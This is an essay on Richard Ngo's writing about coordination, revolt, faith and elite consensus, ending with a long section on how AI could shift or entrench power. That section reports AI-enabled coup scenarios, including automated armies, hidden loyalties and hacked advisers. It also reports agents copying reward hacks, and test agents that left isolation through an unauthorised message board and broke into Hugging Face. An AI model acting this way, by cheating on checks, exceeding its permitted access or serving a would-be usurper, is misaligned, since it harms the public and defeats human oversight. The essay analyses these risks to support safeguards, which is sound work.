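Much of what Ngo describes needs no new decision theory. He says that people can read someone's resolve from his gait, expression and voice, and from how his position changes over time. These signals affect other people through ordinary causation. If a man's visible determination brings out enough neighbours to raise the chance of success from 20% to 40%, causal decision theory also values joining at +10. Yeltsin's speeches in August 1991 worked this way, since soldiers and plotters heard about them.

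Causal theorists can even recommend becoming a committed person. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 in an open one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal theorist may think it rational to make oneself disposed to take only the closed box, while insisting that taking both is the rational act when the time comes. Joining an uprising is easier for the theory to justify. Taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, but joining is a person's best choice once he expects enough others to turn out, and Singh's officers coordinate by this kind of causal reasoning alone.

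The other theories matter most when an unknown person sits at home, unseen, deciding whether to risk his life. Ngo describes this case most vividly, and it is also where the correlation is hardest to establish.

### Abraham and the three archetypes

Ngo calls this person's decision a leap of faith and turns to Kierkegaard to explain it. In the Book of Genesis, God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham travels for three days, binds the boy and draws the knife before an angel stops him. Kierkegaard is amazed that Abraham was ready to kill Isaac and yet believed all along that he would keep him.

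Ngo develops three archetypes of commitment. The pragmatist adopts a strong belief when the expected value of doing so is high enough. This works up to a point, but others can tell that he will change his mind if the calculation changes, so they never fully rely on him. The knight of resignation accepts the worst outcome in advance and fights on without hope. He is more dependable, but because he won't think about success, he is bad at planning for it and at inspiring others. The knight of faith faces the worst case, sees no mechanism that could save him, and still believes that things will turn out well. Ngo's examples of the knight of faith are Washington stepping down after two terms, Churchill holding out against Nazi Germany, Gandhi committing himself to non-violence and Alexei Navalny returning to Russia.

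Both knights have a threshold of zero, and everyone knows it. Ngo thinks this makes such people fixed points that everyone else must plan around. The idea is plausible, but it fits badly with his decision theory. A man who would march whether his city was bold or timid learns nothing about the city from his own marching. His commitment can still change what other people do, but only through ordinary causes, and only if they know about it.

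Kierkegaard, in *Fear and Trembling (selections)*, describes rather different knights. He imagines a young man in love with a princess he cannot marry. The knight of resignation gives her up but keeps his love in a form that events cannot affect, so he no longer minds if she marries a prince. The knight of faith gives her up just as completely, but also believes that he will marry her, because nothing is impossible for God. Kierkegaard insists on distinguishing the absurd from the improbable, and the knight must recognise that the marriage is impossible in human terms. A rebel who hopes that his neighbours will rebel too is betting on something improbable, which is a much more common kind of courage.

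The two accounts also differ on whether other people can recognise the knight of faith. Ngo's knight draws others to him because his sincerity shows in how he walks and talks. In Kierkegaard, it is the knights of resignation who have a recognisable gait, "dancing and bold". The knight of faith looks like a clerk or a shopkeeper, goes for a walk on Sunday and wonders what his wife is cooking. The congregation could not coordinate around him because nobody could pick him out.

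Abraham is more isolated than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Søren Kierkegaard* explains that he cannot justify himself in language that others share, whereas a "tragic hero" such as Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter for the state, can. Churchill and Gandhi constantly explained themselves to the public, so by this standard they are closer to tragic heroes. The entry also warns against taking the views in *Fear and Trembling* as Kierkegaard's own, because he wrote it under the name Johannes de silentio, a narrator who says he lacks faith and cannot understand Abraham.

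Scholars disagree about what the absurdity is. Adams (1990), in *The Knight of Faith*, takes it to be mainly the practical paradox of renouncing someone you love while gladly accepting them. Schönbaumsfeld, in *The Aesthetic as Mirror of Faith in Kierkegaard’s Fear and Trembling*, observes that the common reading, in which resignation is a first step towards faith, seems to give the knight inconsistent beliefs. Ngo's version has the same problem, since his knight sees no way to be saved and yet expects to be saved. Ngo wants faith to solve the difficulty of predicting a crowd, which neither reading addresses.

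### Telling faith from delusion

Ngo compares the leap of faith to "hyperstition", the philosopher Nick Land's word for an idea that people bring about by believing in it. Land mostly applies it to very large ideas, such as capitalism, progress and AGI. Singh's "making a fact" works similarly, but over a single night.

One reader found the knight of faith hard to distinguish from a wishful thinker. In the reader's analogy, a rationalist tossing ten coins expects five heads and a desperate optimist expects ten, but Ngo's knight seems to expect twenty. Ngo has a partial answer, which is that people, unlike coins, sometimes respond to what others believe about them. But belief usually improves the odds without guaranteeing success. In the uprising example, faith that doubles the chance of success still leaves a 60% chance of failure. Joining may be the right choice, but anyone certain of success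 is wrong about the odds. Navalny, who returned to Russia in January 2021, was arrested on landing and died in prison three years later.

Ngo admits that he has no simple recipe for deciding when to have faith, and that Kierkegaard offers none beyond faith in God. He suggests grounding faith in values that many people share, such as moral principles or a group identity, and acting out of love or excitement instead of fear. Others can then recognise something of themselves in the person acting, whose stand becomes a Schelling point. A person's private fears attract no one because few others share them. Ngo adds that a leader driven by fear for the group may attract followers, but will create a "neurotic and self-destructive movement".

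This advice is more useful for attracting followers than for deciding whether to lead them. Love of country has inspired disastrous wars as well as liberation movements. Following the advice also requires knowing which values other people hold, which preference falsification conceals. Another reader proposed the more cautious method of sounding people out in private and starting with small groups before attempting anything national, which would replace some of the faith with evidence.

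Six months after publication, Ngo added a postscript saying that he felt hesitant about having focused so much on popular revolt. Marching against an oppressive government can be admirable, he wrote, but it is also "very mob-like" and does not ensure that the next government will be better, as many Iranian revolutionaries discovered. He also rewrote the ending, which had pictured people taking to the streets "with the knight of faith in the lead". He is now more interested in faith directed at building a just, well-governed coalition, though he says he isn't yet sure what he means by that. The postscript addresses a real gap, because a threshold model works the same way whether or not the crowd's cause is just.

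### The consensus of power

In a follow-up post, Ngo turns from crowds to elites and asks how powerful people can coordinate when nobody is directing them. His answer is the consensus of power, a term he took from the writer Ben Landau-Taylor. He defines it as the norms that are common knowledge among the ruling elite, with powerful people counting for more. These norms include which factions to favour, which ideas are respectable and which behaviour to punish.

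Punishment keeps the norms in place. An official may not care that a colleague has said something forbidden, but he expects others to punish him for associating with the colleague, because they expect to be punished if they don't. So he joins in the criticism, which gives everyone else another reason to do the same. Ngo calls people who consistently uphold the consensus "apparatchiks". A norm can survive this way even if most apparatchiks dislike it.

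An elite consensus can look like a conspiracy from outside, but Ngo expects the two to behave differently. A conspiracy has leaders, so it can carry out a complicated plan, but exposing or removing them can destroy it. A consensus is robust because thousands of people maintain it by watching one another and adjusting, with no leaders to remove or secret documents to leak. This also makes it slow to change course, because nobody will back a new position until everyone knows it is safe, and somebody has to take a risk before that can happen. It usually takes a large public failure to break this deadlock.

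Ngo illustrates this with Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Leading Democrats had doubts about Biden's candidacy, but none wanted to be the first to challenge a sitting president. The debate on 27 June gave them a shared occasion to speak, much as Acheampong's letter gave Ghana's generals an occasion to meet. Criticism surged, and Biden withdrew on 21 July. Ngo argues that a conspiracy strong enough to remove Biden would have chosen a more electable replacement than Kamala Harris, whereas a consensus could settle only on the most prominent candidate.

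The first half of this argument is persuasive. Polls had long shown that most Americans thought Biden too old, so the debate did more to let Democrats say so openly than to change what they suspected, although it also gave them new evidence that he would lose. The inference from Harris is weaker, because a group strong enough to force a candidate out can still disagree about the successor. Biden endorsed Harris the day he withdrew, and she could take over the campaign's money. Senior Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had also pressed Biden in private, so the episode probably involved some deliberate organising as well as a bandwagon.

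Ngo recommends that people who want to oppose a consensus act where its supporters have no settled view, as Elon Musk did by buying Twitter, or provoke those supporters into overreaching. His model for the second strategy is Gandhi's Salt March. Both strategies take courage, and Ngo thinks experienced insiders attempt too little because they mistake conformists for believers. He does not measure how many are conformists. Editors who went to the same universities and write for the same readers may run similar stories because they sincerely agree, and they would not change their minds as easily when prevailing opinion shifted.

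### Critics of the follow-up

One reader told Ngo that the humanities had "done to death" the idea of a ruling class with shared assumptions, and that such classes have always come from institutions like Oxford, Harvard and Peking University. Ngo replied that he wasn't surprised to be reinventing ideas, since he has little background in the humanities. But he wanted concepts that draw on game theory and fit his thinking about how intelligence works, and he doubted that Foucault or Habermas would supply them.

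Others suggested closer matches. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), Václav Havel described a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan to avoid trouble, and so adds to the pressure on everyone else to do the same. The economist Avner Greif has used game theory to study institutions. Ngo's own post also falls short of the formal theory he prefers. He concedes that threshold models fit this setting poorly, and that he cannot yet define precisely how to weight people by power. The weighting is also somewhat circular, because he thinks power itself comes largely from influence over the consensus.

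The other complaint was that his cases are partisan. Ngo says that "wokeness" was his central example and that it would have felt dishonest to hide this. He starts from the blogger Curtis Yarvin, an opponent of democracy, who calls universities and the press "the cathedral". One critic said Yarvin simply dislikes what the consensus happens to favour. Another objected to the word "apparatchik", because Soviet officials drew their power from a party, while Western activists associate freely. Ngo answered that Yarvin deserved some credit for noticing a problem years before the consensus "did kinda go insane". The first critic thought this was easy to predict, because dominant groups have embraced delusions from the Bavarian witch hunts to McCarthyism.

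Some of Ngo's examples are also overstated. He lists Biden's decline and Britain's grooming gangs among the subjects that the mainstream media avoided, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Biden's decline three weeks before his 2024 debate with Donald Trump, and *The Times* of London began exposing the gangs in 2011. The mechanism does not seem specific to either political side. Mitt Romney told his biographer that Republican senators who praised Trump in public mocked him in private. Ngo's post has a category for this, the "consensus of the court", in which officials compete to anticipate what one ruler wants. He also warns that the populist movements now fighting wokeness could become just as unhinged.

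## How AI could shift or entrench power

*Power Lies Trembling* mentions AGI (artificial general intelligence) only as an example of a hyperstition and does not cover what would happen if machines replaced the soldiers and officials whose expectations keep a ruler in place. Ngo has discussed AI and power elsewhere, and other researchers have connected Singh's theory of coups with forecasts about AI.

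### Two fears about AI

In a talk he gave in Boston shortly before the 2024 US election and published in March 2025, Ngo said that people who worry about AI tend to fear either anarchy or concentrated power. Those who fear anarchy expect AI to let small groups do enormous damage, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon that once required a leading scientist, so they favour central control. Those who fear concentrated power expect a few officials, companies or AI systems to end up in charge of everyone else. They favour decentralisation and openness.

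Ngo attributed the first fear mainly to Democrats and East Coast elites, who have watched a few Silicon Valley engineers gain influence over what the whole country reads. He attributed the second to Republicans and West Coast elites, with Elon Musk as his main example. He leaned towards the second camp but thought both had a point, and he worried that AI safety would become as polarised as the two parties.

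Some readers disputed this distinction. They pointed out that the American left has campaigned for years against the power of technology companies and also distrusts firms such as Palantir that work for the security services. One reader doubted that Musk would give power away if he could collect it. Ngo replied that the left mostly objects to corporate power, and that people inside government find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. His reply preserves part of the distinction, but it also means that both camps fear concentrated power and differ over whose power they fear.

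Ngo's proposed model for governing AI was the US Constitution, which was written to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He argued that an agency that can approve or veto AI systems would not be enough, and that the more powerful AI becomes, the more its rules need the checks and balances of a constitution. He also called for governing *with* AI, which might, for example, give a neutral opinion in a political dispute, but he admitted that he didn't yet know what this would look like. One difficulty suggested by his own theory is that a neutral opinion settles a dispute only if each side expects the other to accept it.

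### Replacing the people who have to obey

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed argument about AI and coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Their first premise is that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order.

The next premise is that people's cooperation depends on what they expect of one another. Davidson explained this, drawing on Singh, in Filan's August 2025 podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said such expectations also protect mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

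The remaining premises are that sufficiently advanced AI systems could do these people's jobs, including the fighting, and that developers could build them to obey one person. A ruler would then need far fewer willing humans to seize or keep power. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied and would not cooperate. A government that could automate those people's work would have less reason to give up power.

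This conclusion goes beyond Singh's theory, which explains how plotters win over officers. A plotter with a fully automated army would not need to do that. A preference cascade also couldn't easily bring down a ruler with such an army, because he would still have it even if everyone came out against him at once.

Partial automation is more likely to come first than full automation, and a threshold model shows how it could change a coup. Neither Ngo nor Forethought makes this calculation, and the numbers are invented. Suppose each officer joins a coup once he expects a certain share of the force to take part, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 30% for the boldest officer to 70% for the most cautious. In an all-human force, the coup succeeds if officers expect more than 50% to take part and fails if they expect less.

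Suppose machines loyal to the plotter replace a share *m* of the force. If officers expect a share *x* of the force to take part, the share that actually takes part is *m* + (1 − *m*)*F*(*x*), where *F* is the officers' social behaviour curve. When *m* is 20%, the tipping point falls from 50% to 40%. Once *m* passes 30%, the tipping point disappears. The machines are enough to bring in the boldest officers, who bring in the next boldest, and the coup succeeds whatever anyone expected beforehand. A ruler could therefore gain most of the advantage long before replacing every soldier.

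### Risks and safeguards

Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely. Institutions might openly deploy AI that answers to a single leader. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into the AI systems that institutions use. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

Under the safeguards proposed against these risks, developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, and independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and divide control of it among many people. Companies would give legislators, auditors and other outsiders information about their most capable systems and access to them. Forethought recommends sharing most AI abilities widely and restricting the most dangerous ones to several trusted bodies that watch one another,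 which partly addresses both of the fears Ngo described.

*Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, points out that a leader might remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that some of them, such as contract terms, need the other party's consent to change, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would try only if a chance arose. It also hopes that a broad consensus against AI-enabled coups, formed early, would let powerful people keep each other in check. This too depends on shared expectations, because an official is more likely to defend a safeguard if he expects others to join him.

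Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps, each about 40% likely, which would give 16%. He then wondered aloud whether the figure should be higher.

### Who would let it happen?

People would first have to permit the automation, and generals, engineers, legislators and judges could all object before a robot army answered to one person. Forethought expects military competition or an emergency to weaken their resistance, and notes that a head of state can reasonably claim the armed forces should follow the commander-in-chief.

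In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The dispute suggests that a company's refusal has little effect unless its competitors also refuse, so the companies face a coordination game of their own. They play it over years rather than hours, which gives them more opportunities to object but may make each decision seem less important.

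AI that is bound to the law could also make coups harder. In the invented example, if a fifth of the force is machines that always resist a coup, the tipping point rises from 50% to 60%. If the machines make up more than 30%, the coup fails even if every officer joins at the start, because the most cautious officers see too little support and drop out, and others follow. This effect depends on the machines resisting rather than doing nothing. Davidson told Filan that if 10% of a force were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, the 10% would be enough for a coup.

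Filan objected that a country can follow its laws too closely. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and AI that enforced British law would presumably have helped to suppress it. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the proposal might lock in too much. Nobody has to decide today which side soldiers would take if California seceded, but a government that automates its army will build an answer into it, perhaps without noticing. Davidson suggested that AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were being reasonable, but those predictions would depend heavily on who defines "reasonable".

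The AI may also be disloyal to the person who thinks he controls it. Davidson replies that this deters a plotter only if he knows about it. If he wrongly trusts the machines, the coup goes ahead and the machines may later take power from him. Davidson also accepts that a coup would become more tempting if everyone knew researchers had solved the problem of making AI do what its operators want. For now, would-be plotters have some reason for caution, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to.

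### What people believe about each other

AI can also change expectations without replacing people. Forethought describes a scenario in which most of an army relies on one AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. The hacked adviser would serve the same purpose as the radio station in what Singh calls "making a fact". Unlike a broadcast, though, an adviser speaks to each officer privately, so it would create common knowledge only if officers knew that their colleagues were getting the same advice from the same system.

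Fabricated opinion could have a similar effect on the public. Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) that coordinated AI accounts could make a fringe view look popular. In an experiment that became public the same year, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They reported that the comments succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. The comments broke the forum's rules, and the researchers did not publish the study. It measured changes in users' own opinions, not in their estimates of what others think. Those estimates matter more for a cascade, and fake accounts could shift them without changing anyone's own opinion.

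People who know that AI can fake a crowd may also stop believing in real ones. This would make it harder for a government to fake support, but it would hurt dissidents more, since they need others to see how many of them there are.

Surveillance affects the other half of Kuran's theory, the penalty for speaking. People often say things under a pseudonym that they would not say under their own names. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues used AI to match pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles. When they set the system so that nine out of ten of its matches were right, it identified about two thirds of the users. A government with such a tool could learn what its citizens privately think, while the citizens still would not know what others think. In Kuran's account, revolutions usually surprise rulers as much as everyone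 else, and knowing citizens' private views would remove one reason for the rulers' surprise.

The same technology can uncover hidden agreement. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Among those from the general workforce, 69% mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work, and some said they did not tell colleagues they used it. Publishing a figure like this can change behaviour, as the experiment with Saudi husbands showed. But Anthropic also released the transcripts with names removed, and within weeks Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, had used ordinary AI tools to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. People will stop being candid with an AI interviewer if they expect someone to identify them.

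### Do AI agents follow each other?

The calculations above assumed that machines never change sides. But experiments suggest that AI agents can influence one another much as people do. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a coordination game. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. A large enough minority that kept using a different name could then convert everyone else.

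Sumer Vaid studied how cheating spreads among AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), which covers 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

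Vaid also found that rejecting a teammate's cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. This suggests that the agents were not simply calculating what would benefit them, because an agent that expected the same rejection would have had little reason to copy the cheat. An officer in a coup, by contrast, follows the others because he fears ending up on the losing side. The agents also faced no rival leaders and no punishment for choosing the wrong one. The experiments show that bad behaviour can spread quickly among AI agents, but Vaid did not test whether agents would abandon one authority for another. The results do weaken the assumption that a machine that obeys the law when tested alone will still obey it after seeing another machine break it.

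In the Hugging Face break-in, agents coordinated outside an experiment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, which is not a political goal, but a message board that every agent can read is a good way to create common knowledge.

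Ngo's decision theory may suit AI agents better than people, because copies of one AI model very often reason alike, while strangers in a city may not. This could help an army of copies act together, whether to refuse an illegal order or to obey it. Using several suppliers, as Forethought advises, would make the army's decisions less correlated.

### Opinion about AI itself

Expectations also shape what people say about AI. A reader of *Power Lies Trembling* suggested that people may doubt AI is dangerous because others doubt it. The same reader suggested that investors may put so little money into safety simply because they see no risk. Surveys could help separate these explanations by asking people what they think and what they believe others think.

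Ngo also sees this problem inside AI companies. In 2026 he wrote that fear of crossing OpenAI's executives had governed many of his actions there, and that he often made excuses for conduct that contradicted the company's stated goals. He argues that employees who object should quit, because a resignation is simple, easy to verify, and something everybody knows that everybody knows about. An employee who stays, campaigns internally and gives away his salary leaves others unsure where he stands. The point about common knowledge is sound, but resignations also remove the people most willing to object, so those who remain have fewer potential allies.

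Such employees risk losing money and influence, but they don't face violence. Ngo has doubted that lessons from protests against authoritarian governments apply to campaigns against AI companies, since protesters find it much easier to speak out when they aren't at risk of violence. For the same reason, silence about AI probably hides less disagreement than silence under a dictatorship.

Ngo's most direct comment on AI policy is a footnote to his post on the consensus of power. Most people working on AI governance, he wrote, took positions that would sound reasonable in Washington and did not plan for rapid shifts in acceptable opinion, though he considers such shifts predictable. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, outsiders brought the risks of AI into mainstream politics. He names Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling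 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

The criticism is fair if "predictable" means that a shift was likely at some point. Kuran's theory implies that nobody could have known when, so the practical lesson is to prepare proposals in advance. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* recommends this and expects the next opening to follow an AI disaster. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* is a 2026 post by the head of a think tank, who admits to having a stake in the matter. It claims that Anthropic's Fable 5 model has already created a brief opening, but that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks.

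Ngo does not assume that a shift in opinion will help. In his Boston talk, he predicted that nearly everyone would come to worry about AI as it grew more powerful, and that perhaps half of them would then make things worse, without anyone knowing which half. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a passage in which, by 2026, he described trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously as one of the strategies likely to repeat past mistakes.
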